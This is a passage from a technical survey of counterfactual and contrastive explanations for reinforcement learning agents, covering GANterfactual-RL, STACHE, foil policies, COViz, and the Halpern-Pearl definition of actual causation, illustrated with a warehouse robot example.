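Huber and colleagues wanted a simpler method that uses the target action more directly. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, borrows from image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn horses in photographs into zebras while keeping the background. Each action defines a domain, the set of frames in which the agent chooses that action. To explain why the agent went left rather than right, GANterfactual-RL translates the actual frame from the "left" domain into the "right" domain.

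The method uses StarGAN, an existing design that can translate between many domains. It consists of a generator G and a discriminator D, which are trained against each other. Training aims to reduce or increase three quantities, called losses. In the formulas, E is an average over the training data.

The adversarial loss makes the images realistic:

L_adv = E[D_src(s)] − E[D_src(G(s, a′))] − gradient penalty

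D_src is the discriminator's score for how real an image looks. The discriminator learns to increase L_adv by giving real frames high scores and generated ones low scores, while the generator learns to reduce it by producing images that score highly. The gradient penalty stabilises training by keeping the score from changing too steeply between similar images.

The action loss has one version for each network:

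L_cls(real) = E[−log D_cls(a | s)]
L_cls(generated) = E[−log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′))]

D_cls, a second output of the discriminator, estimates the probability that the agent takes a given action in a given frame. The discriminator learns this from real frames and the actions the agent took in them. The generator learns to produce images that D_cls assigns to the target action. The loss is 0.69 if D_cls gives the target action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

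The reconstruction loss discourages unnecessary changes:

L_rec = E[‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁]

The generator translates the frame to the new action and then back, and the loss sums the pixel-by-pixel differences between the result and the original frame. If the generator discards details in the first translation, it cannot restore them in the second.

Huber and colleagues give the action loss a weight of 1 and the reconstruction loss a weight of 10. The generator therefore minimises L_adv + L_cls(generated) + 10 L_rec, and the discriminator minimises −L_adv + L_cls(real).

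The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, so it works for any kind of agent. To collect varied frames, the researchers made the agent act at random 20% of the time, then discarded the frames with random actions. They also removed duplicates and used equal numbers of frames for each action. When they omitted this preparation for one Pacman agent, the share of images that produced the intended action dropped from 59% to 45%.

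The generator is trained with D_cls in place of the agent, and D_cls is trained only on the pairs of frames and actions in the logs. At the warehouse junction, such a generator would both remove the worker and turn off the light, because on every logged trip by the short corridor there was no worker and the light was off. The resulting image would make the robot go Short, but it would not show which change was responsible.

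### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Huber and colleagues use three measures of quality to compare the two methods. In the formulas, S is the number of colour values in an image, each between 0 and 255.

- Validity is the share of generated states in which the agent really does choose the intended other action.
- Proximity is 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 × S), which equals 1 when nothing has changed and falls as the total change in colour grows.
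- Sparsity is the share of colour values that stay exactly the same.

They tested three Pacman agents with different rewards, and also the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, Olson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
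| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

GANterfactual-RL did better for every agent, but it still failed in 30% to 54% of cases. The results for Olson's method are close to chance, which is about 17% because Space Invaders has six actions and about one image in six would succeed even if the target had no influence on how the agent responded to the image.

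Proximity was between 0.992 and 0.998 for both methods, so it hardly distinguishes them. Objects in these games are small, so turning 1% of the screen from black to white might add or remove a ghost but would still leave a proximity of 0.99.

### What people learned about the Pacman agents

Finding a defective agent is a fairly simple task, so Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states also help people understand different strategies. Participants saw five game states for each of the three Pacman agents, with the agent's action in each state. Two groups also saw a counterfactual for each state and could move a slider to blend one into the other. All participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and earned a point per agent if they picked the right one.

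| Explanations | People | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |
| Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| None | 30 | 0.80 |

GANterfactual-RL significantly outperformed both no explanation (p = 0.001) and Olson's method (p = 0.038). The evidence that Olson's method helped at all is weaker. The researchers expected its images to mislead people and tested only for that, which gave p = 0.953. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly 0.1.

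The groups were also not entirely comparable. Each began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave nonsensical or unusually quick answers, or who looked at no counterfactual states for one of the agents. The last rule could not apply to the group without explanations, so the people left in the other two groups may have been more attentive.

A better understanding of the agents did not lead to better-calibrated trust. Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them if they wanted a high score, and which if they wanted to survive a long time. Neither kind of counterfactual state improved their choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to understand the game. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but the agent rewarded for surviving lasted about 6,490 steps and scored 944 points, while the one that chased blue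 ghosts lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036.

The explanations also did not make people more satisfied. After the first task, the group without explanations gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.20 for the group with Olson's method (p = 0.004). The GANterfactual-RL group was not more satisfied than the group without explanations either, and the test result (p = 0.996 for higher satisfaction) suggests that it was less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual artifacts in the images.

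### How images that fail can still reveal a flaw

A counterfactual state is meant to show a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Huber and colleagues tested Olson's method on the two agents from Olson and colleagues' study and found that, in more than 80% of the states it produced, the agent would not have acted differently. Yet images from the method helped 90% of people find the flawed agent.

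Huber and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which removes from the code whatever helps to predict the action, so the generator has to redraw it. An object that the agent can't see has little connection with its actions, so it stays in the code and the generator copies it unchanged. Over many images, the viewer learns which objects vary with the action, and that pattern can be right even if most of the images would not make the agent choose the intended action.

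The images worked so well for a hidden ship because people can discover what an agent ignores just by noticing what stays the same. To understand a strategy, they have to see how an object must change to alter the action, for instance whether a ghost must be nearer or farther away. An image that fails to change the action is an unreliable guide to that. Even inferring what an agent ignores has a limit, because the encoder removes anything correlated with the action. It would remove both the warning light and the worker, regardless of which one the robot relied on.

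The test may also partly explain the low validity. Atari agents receive the last four frames so that they can detect movement, but both generators produce a single frame. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times, so the agent received a motionless scene. Samadi and colleagues criticise this procedure because it can give misleading labels. The procedure can't fully explain the low validity, though, because GANterfactual-RL reached 53% and 70% on the same agents under the same conditions.

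An engineer can avoid false claims by running each counterfactual image through the agent and discarding those that don't change its action. Some decisions will then have no explanation.

### Perfect validity with the same scene every time

Samadi and colleagues train their generator with the action loss −log π(a′ | s′), which is computed from the agent's own response to the generated state. Their generator produces all four frames. They also use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the agent's decision, and add a loss that penalizes changes to other pixels. In a highway driving task, validity rose from 77% without the two saliency-based losses to 100% with both.

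When they tested all three methods on newly trained Space Invaders agents, Olson's method had the highest validity:

| Method | Validity across three agents |
|---|---|
| Olson's method | 71–100% |
| SAFE-RL | 46–57% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 30–35% |

Olson's method had overfitted and was showing repeated scenes. A generator can achieve perfect validity by memorising one frame for each action and producing it regardless of the state, but such a frame explains nothing about the decision. Measuring proximity and sparsity helps expose this problem. For one agent, Olson's method altered 53% of the pixels, while SAFE-RL altered only 20%.

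Olson's method scored 17% to 18% for validity in one test and 71% to 100% in another test on the same game. The tests used different agents, training data and generator settings. A validity score from one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do in another.

The saliency map discourages the generator from changing anything outside the marked pixels, so if the map misses a feature that the agent relies on, the explanation will probably miss it too. Huber and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether such maps faithfully represent an agent's reasoning.

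None of the three measures checks whether a counterfactual state is plausible, meaning that it obeys the rules of the environment. Saulières shows a generated Ms. Pacman frame in which the agent supposedly moves left, although Ms. Pacman is missing from the frame. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) found that, in a simulated bike-sharing system, only 82% of the states generated by an adapted GANterfactual-RL respected limits such as station capacity.

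### Diffusion models and edited traffic scenes

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, now produce better images than the adversarial networks behind these methods. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes how each step combines the model's ordinary prediction, which keeps the image plausible, with a guidance term that pushes it towards the target class. In principle, the probability that an agent's policy gives to a′ could supply the guidance. Samadi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet investigated diffusion models well for reinforcement learning agents.

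The closest work from 2026 edits scenes for self-driving systems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a program detects the objects in a front-camera image, and a vision-language model proposes at most one change. A diffusion-based editor makes the change, and the driving system plans again with all other inputs unchanged. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians from real frames, verifies every removal with a detector, and compares how the plans of six driving policies change.

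These programs make a chosen change and then observe its effect, whereas a counterfactual generator starts with a different action and searches for a change that leads to it. Editing one named object gives a clearer causal test, because a generator may alter several things at once. But this test doesn't show that the edit was the smallest that would have worked, and it reveals only the influences that somebody thought to test.

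*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates counterfactual states with a reverse world model, a network that predicts what came before the present state. The network produces an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a study, these explanations made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. They also increased satisfaction and trust, which GANterfactual-RL did not.

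A designer may prefer to change the agent. *BXRL* (2026) discusses COUNTERPOL, a method that looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. For a car that collides too often, that change might be to slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead.

### Searching every nearby state

When a state is a short list of discrete features, a program can find the nearest counterfactual state exactly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for deterministic policies. The method requires only a way to look up the policy's action in any given state.

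The user first decides which features describe a state and whether each is numerical or categorical. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical features, plus 1 for every categorical feature that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is the smallest possible, usually 1.

An explanation then consists of the minimal counterfactuals and the robustness region. The minimal counterfactuals are all the states with a different action that are as close as possible to the actual state. The robustness region is the set of states that the program can reach from the actual state by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the action changing. A state with the same action is outside the region if every path to it passes through a state with a different action.

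The program uses breadth-first search, checking the actual state, then all states at distance 1, then those at distance 2, and so on. If the action in a state is the same, the program adds the state to the region and continues to its neighbours. Otherwise, it records the state as a counterfactual and doesn't search onward from it. It can't miss a minimal counterfactual, because all closer states have the original action and so don't block the search.

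Elashkin and Grumberg's main example is Taxi, a standard test task on a 5 × 5 grid. A taxi must collect a passenger at one of four landmarks, R, G, Y or B, and drive them to another. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or inside the taxi) and the destination, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

In the first case, the taxi is at R in the top left corner, the passenger is waiting there, and the destination is Y. The trained agent chooses Pickup. The actual state has nine neighbours:

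- two in which the taxi is one cell away
- four in which the passenger is somewhere else
- three with a different destination

The robustness region contains 3 states, which differ only in the destination. Two of the nine neighbours therefore keep the action, and the other seven are minimal counterfactuals. Moving the taxi or the passenger makes the agent drive instead, as it should. One change of destination also alters the action, presumably the change to R, where the passenger already is. That situation arises only once a ride is over.

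In the second case, the taxi is in the top row, one cell to the right of R, and the passenger is waiting at Y. The trained agent goes South. The region contains 125 states, a quarter of the total, and the agent would still go South for many other combinations of passenger location and destination. In a minimal counterfactual, the taxi starts from a neighbouring cell and the agent goes West.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that, as an agent learns, its regions shrink for actions that require precision and grow for general navigation. The second case supports this, since the agent wrongly chose North halfway through training, and its region contained only the actual state. But the size of a region does not by itself show whether a decision is good. In the first case, the untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region of 9 states was larger than the trained agent's. In another grid task,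 the researchers interpret a region of 2 states as a sign of a brittle policy but the 3 states for Pickup as a sign of competence, and one has to know the task to tell brittleness from competence.

Some evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that people benefit from seeing a range of states. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants received explanations of an AI system's house-price estimates. Counterfactuals that gave an interval significantly improved understanding and trust compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single point did not.

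STACHE's answers are exact only for the features the user chose. In Taxi, moving the passenger to the opposite corner counts as a change of 1 because the landmarks are treated as categories, while moving the taxi the same distance counts as 8. Describing the same task with different features could produce different minimal counterfactuals.

The search also becomes slow when regions are large. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the first counterfactual. This still finds all the minimal counterfactuals but only part of the region. Even this version can't handle raw images. One Atari frame of 84 × 84 grey pixels has up to 14,112 neighbours if a step changes one pixel by one shade, and there are about 100 million frames at distance 2. Removing a ghost would change many pixels, which is far beyond the distances the program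 could search.

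## Explaining an action by comparing it with the alternative the questioner had in mind

One way to explain an action is to keep the situation fixed, replace the action with the alternative the questioner had in mind, and compare what follows. If a customer asks why a warehouse robot took the long way round, the natural answer is that the short way risked hitting somebody. Finding a counterfactual state instead means keeping the policy fixed and changing the situation until the agent acts differently.

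### Why the alternative matters

The case for comparing an action with an alternative rests on Miller's argument that "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" People mostly ask why when something surprises them, and the alternative they have in mind, called the foil, is what they had expected. Knowing the foil therefore helps the explainer find the gap in the questioner's understanding.

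Miller turns this idea into a definition within a structural causal model. For a fact P and a foil Q that can't both be true, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = y, that meets these conditions:

- X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P (an event that brought P about in this particular case).
- Q is false in the actual situation.
- In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of Q.
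- The two settings have no value in common.
- No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

For "Long rather than Short", the pair is "worker present" and "worker absent". If the foil cannot occur in any situation the model allows, no such pair exists, and Miller thinks the right answer is simply that the foil was impossible.

Miller also proved that his definition of a contrastive explanation is equivalent to one built on ordinary explanations, so the contrast selects which parts of an ordinary explanation to give. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) generalises this equivalence to other definitions of an ordinary explanation.

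All of this concerns causes that come before the choice. Because a reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, people may also want to know what the foil would have led to.

### Turning the foil into a policy

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose a way to work this out without the hand-drawn causal graph that Madumal and colleagues need. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program turns that alternative plan into a foil policy by adding two sets of action values:

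Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's learned action value, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. The foil policy chooses the action with the highest Q_f, the sum of the two. At the junction with the worker present, Short is worth −2 and Long is worth 4, so the foil policy chooses Short only if the bonus for Short exceeds 6. A bonus of 6.6 is enough, since it raises Short to 4.6. This 4.6 is used only to choose the action and does not estimate the reward.

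The program learns Q_I in simulation from an artificial reward:

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) × w × [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

w = exp(−(d(s_i, s_t) / σ)²)

Here a_f is the user's action (the foil), a_t is the agent's, s_t is the state the question is about, and s_i is a state later in the simulation. The bracket is meant to be the amount the foil needs to match the agent's action, and ε adds a margin. As printed, the bracket is negative whenever the foil earns less, which would discourage the foil. The two terms in the bracket must swap places for the method to work as described.

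The weight w reduces the bonus as the distance d from the original state grows. The weight is 1 at the original state, 0.37 at distance σ, 0.02 at 2σ and almost zero at 3σ, where the foil policy again behaves like the agent. The discount factor γ_f controls how literally the foil policy follows the question. When γ_f is 0, the policy takes the user's action whenever it is near the original state. When γ_f is near 1, it may first take other actions if they create more chances to take the user's action later.

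The program then simulates both policies with a model of the environment, which it can learn from data. The simulations are separate runs, so chance events can differ between them. Classifiers translate the simulated states into concepts such as "next to the forest" and the actions into outcomes such as "in a trap", which the designer has marked as good or bad. The explanation lists what happens only under the agent's policy, or also what happens only under the foil policy.

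### Comparing the two routes

At the junction with the worker present, the comparison looks like this:

| Consequence | Long | Short | Long minus Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Steps | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Collisions | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Long takes 4 more steps than Short, but Short has 0.5 expected collisions, with a penalty of 20 points each. The robot gives up 4 points to avoid an expected loss of 10. The answer omits the delivery because it happens either way.

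When the environment is random, Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step, but this can hide a risk. If the chance of a collision were 0.4, the most probable trip by the short corridor would contain no collision, and the comparison would show only that Long takes 4 extra steps. Yet Short would be worth 10 − 2 − 0.4 × 20 = 0 on average, still less than Long. They also suggest using a Markov chain, which avoids this problem because it keeps all the probabilities.

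In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid task, picked the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and said which properties had decided their choice. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and explanations with ample information to those with little. The researchers note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple task, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study measured which explanations people preferred, not how well they understood the agent. The preference for ample information also fits poorly with the argument that contrastive explanations help by leaving information out.

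### One different action or a different policy

The question "Why not Short?" does not specify what the agent would do next. If the agent takes one different action and then follows its normal policy π, the foil is worth Q^π(s, a_f). This answers "Was this the right move, given how the agent will act from now on?" If the agent follows a different policy π_f throughout, the foil is worth the total reward expected under that policy, V^π_f(s). This answers "Would another strategy have been better?"

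At the junction, the two values are equal because the robot makes only one choice. Suppose instead that it can turn back after one step into the corridor, before it reaches the worker. With a one-step foil, the robot enters the corridor, returns to its normal policy, turns round and goes Long. It delivers after 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 steps and earns 2, so the explanation is that going Long at once saved two steps. With a sustained foil, it continues past the worker and earns −2 on average, and the explanation includes the risk of a collision. Both comparisons are correct, but the customer learns what was wrong with the short route only from the sustained one.

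A foil can also cover many trips. For example, a manager may ask why the robot doesn't always go Short. If the worker is there on half of all trips, always going Short would earn an average of 3 points per trip, against 6 for the robot's policy. The robot's policy is therefore better by an average of 3 points per trip, although Long beats Short by 6 when the worker is present.

### Showing both outcomes

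*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows one-step foils as video. Its program, COViz, forces a simulated car on a highway to take the agent's second-choice action, then lets the agent drive normally for 7 steps. The video shows the car's actual course, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been. To find informative moments, COViz picks those where the two courses end in states whose values differ most.

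The researchers compared COViz with reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into parts, one for each source of reward, as in the table for the junction. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants saw four moments for each agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. Each participant saw one type of explanation in study 1 and all three types being tested in study 2.

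| Explanation | Share correct, study 1 (115 people) | Share correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Amitai and colleagues describe the single explanations as better than random, but if people had only two options per question, random guessing would have scored 0.5. Although the combination helped people most, 53% ranked it last in study 2, while 57% ranked COViz first.

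The researchers first tried selecting moments with large differences between action values. The agents steered straight back after the forced action, and the two videos looked almost identical. The researchers acknowledge that a single deviation is often negligible or easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

### Experiential Explanations

The agents in the highway study had networks with a separate output for each kind of reward. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, obtain similar information without changing the agent, by training extra models alongside it. Each of these influence predictors covers one source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs, and learns from the agent's own training steps:

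U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c. The bars remove its sign, so U_c measures how strongly the source affects a state, whether it attracts or repels the agent.

When a user asks "Why not up?", the program simulates the agent's path and a path that begins with going up. It averages each source's influence along each path and mentions the sources whose averages differ. One such answer is that going up would take the agent near the stairs, so going down seems safer.

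In a study with 81 people, participants predicted which way an agent would go around a grid containing a goal and coloured objects, some of them dangerous. After each of three episodes, they saw the right answer and, in most groups, an explanation. The researchers set up the first episode so that everybody guessed wrong, and counted only the other two.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
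| Experiential | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Heatmap of state values | 63% (12 of 19) |
| None | 55% (11 of 20) |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The Q-value explanations also compared the two paths, so contrast alone can't account for the experiential group's higher score. A likely reason is that experiential explanations identified the dangerous objects, which the other groups had to work out for themselves.

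The rule for U_c has a weakness as an account of the agent's reasons. Each predictor estimates the influence of its source as if the agent were heading for it, even when the source is harmful, because the rule takes a maximum. A square next to the stairs therefore has a high influence value, although a competent agent could walk past without falling. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that positive influence minus negative influence correctly predicted the agent's action 72% of the time overall and more than 90% of the time where influences were strongest. Where influences are weaker, an explanation may cite a danger that had little to do with the choice.

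### When contrast helps

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested contrast as a way to shorten the description of a whole policy. Participants memorised a simple policy for a character called Alice, then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves in a maze. A complete tree gave an action at every end point, while a contrastive tree gave "same as Alice" wherever the two policies agreed. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points, and large trees had 9 or 10. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions and were left out.

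People were significantly faster with complete trees whenever the contrastive tree was large. When both trees were small, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). People did no better with a small contrastive tree than with a large complete one, and accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. However, these participants had to remember Alice's policy, whereas someone who asks "Why not Short?" already has the foil in mind. The trees also described what the agent does without giving reasons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using contrast to compress a policy than against using it to answer a question.

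*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that plan with explicit beliefs and goals rather than reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including the absence of a colleague with a coffee machine. If the question is why it did not borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain, which are that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

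In a study with 104 usable responses, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a 5-point scale, median trust in a pancake-making robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For a rescue drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Neither type differed significantly from no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two of six scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not expected a toss. COViz has the same risk, because the agent's second choice may not be the alternative the viewer had in mind.

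### Continuous actions and whole trajectories

An insulin pump chooses a quantity, so there is no short list of alternatives from which to pick a foil. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for the closest sequence of actions that would have earned a higher total reward. They measure the distance between the actual actions a_i and the alternatives a′_i as follows:

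D = Σ |a_i − a′_i| / (|a_i| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Doubling any one dose, large or small, adds about 1 to the distance. The researchers train a new policy to maximise total reward minus a multiple of D. They can also fix the action in certain states, for example to respect a doctor's instructions when blood sugar is low. In one simulated hour of insulin treatment, an alternative at distance 1.13 raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

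In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land safely, the method found a better sequence for 81% of test trajectories. Rerunning the agent's original policy found one for 61%, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on the new method. Dong adds in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that the training signal may be too coarse for long tasks, because the penalty for distance depends on the whole trajectory.

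The search looks for the closest sequence of actions that would have been better, so finding one suggests that the agent could have done better. A doctor who asks why the pump gave 2 units rather than 3 gets no answer unless that sequence happens to include 3 units.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) compare whole trajectories. They score each step by the gap between the best and worst action values, multiplied by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the scores over the trajectory. In Lunar Lander, the five top-ranked trajectories earned 207 on average, compared with 117 when they ranked trajectories by the gap alone. They then took the best trajectory, forbade the original action at each state in turn and let the policy continue from there, and every deviation earned less than the original.

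This is weaker evidence about the agent's reasons than it seems. The researchers collected trajectories throughout training and selected one with an excellent outcome, so most deviations from it would look worse regardless of why the agent acted as it did. They also found the method less informative for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

### Asking in ordinary language

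Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn a user's question into a foil. One model selects the type of explanation, and another puts the results into words. Three more write, check and repair any code that the explanation needs. The system accepts three kinds of foil:

- A chosen action, held for a period of time. An example is setting a pump to 2.5 volts.
- A style of behaviour, such as "more conservative". The program moves the action only a fraction α of the way from its previous value to the agent's choice. If the pump is at 2 volts, the agent wants 4 and α is 0.3, the new voltage is 2.6.
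- A new policy, such as a simple on-off controller, which the language model writes as code.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. In one case, the water in a tank first moved away from its target, and the question was what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that this would help that tank but worsen the same problem in another and make overall control worse.

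With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions when given a few labelled examples, and for 96.6% without them. The model that helps repair code greatly reduced failed attempts to write a foil policy. These tests show that the system can build the foil a user describes, but not whether engineers understand the agent better afterwards.

### Did the agent weigh the alternative?

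A robot might choose Long whenever the warning light is on because of a habit it acquired early in training, without estimating what would happen if it chose Short. A simulation would still show that Long takes 4 extra steps and that Short leads to 0.5 expected collisions. The foil's worse outcome justifies the choice, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the foil.

For agents that choose by comparing action values, a good reply is that the comparison is part of what produces the choice. Before it acts, such a robot computes one number for Long and one for Short, and takes the action with the higher number. If an engineer raised its value for Short above 4, the robot would go Short. This reply suits one-step foils best, because Q(s, Short) is meant to estimate their value.

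However, the robot computes only the number −2. It doesn't break this down into "two steps and half a collision", and it may have reached the number without representing a collision at all. Agents with a separate output for each reward, like those in the highway study, come closer to giving the reasons as well, because they use the parts of the value to choose an action. Explanations that use a sustained foil have less support, because the agent has normally never estimated the value of the user's policy.

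Many agents also don't compare action values when they act. In the water-tank agent, one network outputs the pump voltages directly, and other networks estimate action values only to train it. For such an agent, comparing action values can help explain why training favoured an action, but not how the agent selected it on a given occasion.

The simulation and the agent's own values can also differ. Suppose the worker now stands in an alcove, and the real chance of a collision is 0.1. Short is then worth 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, more than Long, but the robot still values Short at −2 and goes Long. An accurate simulation would show that going Long was a mistake, but we would need the robot's own values to see that it went Long because its value for Short was too low.

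## Explaining an outcome by finding which decisions actually caused it

When a parcel arrives late, the warehouse manager wants to know which decision delayed it. Knowing what tends to delay parcels is not enough. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) illustrates the difference with a cancer patient. "Smoking causes cancer" describes a general tendency, but the patient wants to know the actual cause of their own cancer.

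### The but-for test

The simplest test for an actual cause comes from the law. An action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred but for the action. This test gives the right answer when the warehouse robot takes the short corridor past the worker and collides. If the robot had gone Long, it would not have collided, so choosing Short was a cause.

The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a robot carrying a parcel has to pass through a narrow aisle while a red robot and a blue robot work nearby. Either of these two robots alone can block the aisle by standing in it.

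- **Joint entry.** The red and blue robots enter from opposite ends at the same moment. Had the red robot stayed out, the blue one would still have blocked the aisle, and the same holds the other way round. By the but-for test, neither robot's decision caused the delay.
- **Red first.** The red robot enters. The blue robot was about to enter too, but finds the aisle occupied and stops outside. Had the red robot stayed out, the blue one would have blocked the aisle instead. By the but-for test, the red robot's decision was not a cause, although no other robot was in the way.

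Philosophers call joint entry a case of overdetermination and the red-first case one of pre-emption. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives a legal example of pre-emption in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Many juries would call fire A the cause, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed the house anyway.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

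Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let the analyst apply it under a contingency, that is, after setting some other variables by intervention. For example, if the blue robot had stayed out, the outcome would have depended on the red robot's decision. Deciding which contingencies to allow is hard, because with no restriction the blue robot would also count as a cause in the red-first case.

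The definition applies to a structural causal model whose noise is already settled. Let X be the suspected variables, x their actual values and φ the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: X = x made a difference to φ, in a sense that depends on the version of the definition.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, "dropping a lit match and sneezing" could be a cause of a forest fire.

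In the original version, from 2001, AC2 has two parts:

- AC2(a): there are other values x′ for X, and a setting w of some other variables W, such that φ would not have occurred with X = x′ and W = w.
- AC2(b): with X back at x and W still at w, φ would have occurred, even if the analyst also holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. Part (b) checks that X = x is enough for the outcome under that contingency.

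The updated version, from 2005, strengthens part (b). The outcome must also occur when the analyst changes only some of the variables in W and lets the rest follow their usual equations. An example from Hopkins and Pearl prompted this change. Person A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the original version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Under the updated version it isn't a cause, because if the analyst stops C from shooting but leaves B alone, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

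Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces both parts with one:

- AC2(aᵐ): there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have occurred with X = x′ and every variable in W held at its actual value.

The analyst may now hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. This makes part (b) unnecessary, because setting variables to the values they already had changes nothing.

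Halpern proves that a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions. He also proves that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under both earlier versions. He knows of no way to show that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by how well they handle examples.

### The two robots under each version

Joint entry needs only one equation, where Red and Blue are 1 if the robot heads for the aisle:

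- Blocked := 1 if Red = 1 or Blue = 1, otherwise 0

Under the earlier versions, the analyst can set Blue to 0. The aisle is then blocked if Red is 1 and clear if Red is 0, so the red robot's decision is a cause. The blue robot's decision is a cause by the same argument. Under the modified version, the analyst can hold Blue only at its actual value, 1, and the aisle stays blocked whatever the red robot does. Neither decision is a cause by itself, but setting both to 0 clears the aisle, so the two decisions together form one cause.

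The red-first case needs more variables, because the equation above doesn't record which robot got in:

- RedIn := Red
- BlueIn := 1 if Blue = 1 and RedIn = 0, otherwise 0
- Blocked := 1 if RedIn = 1 or BlueIn = 1, otherwise 0

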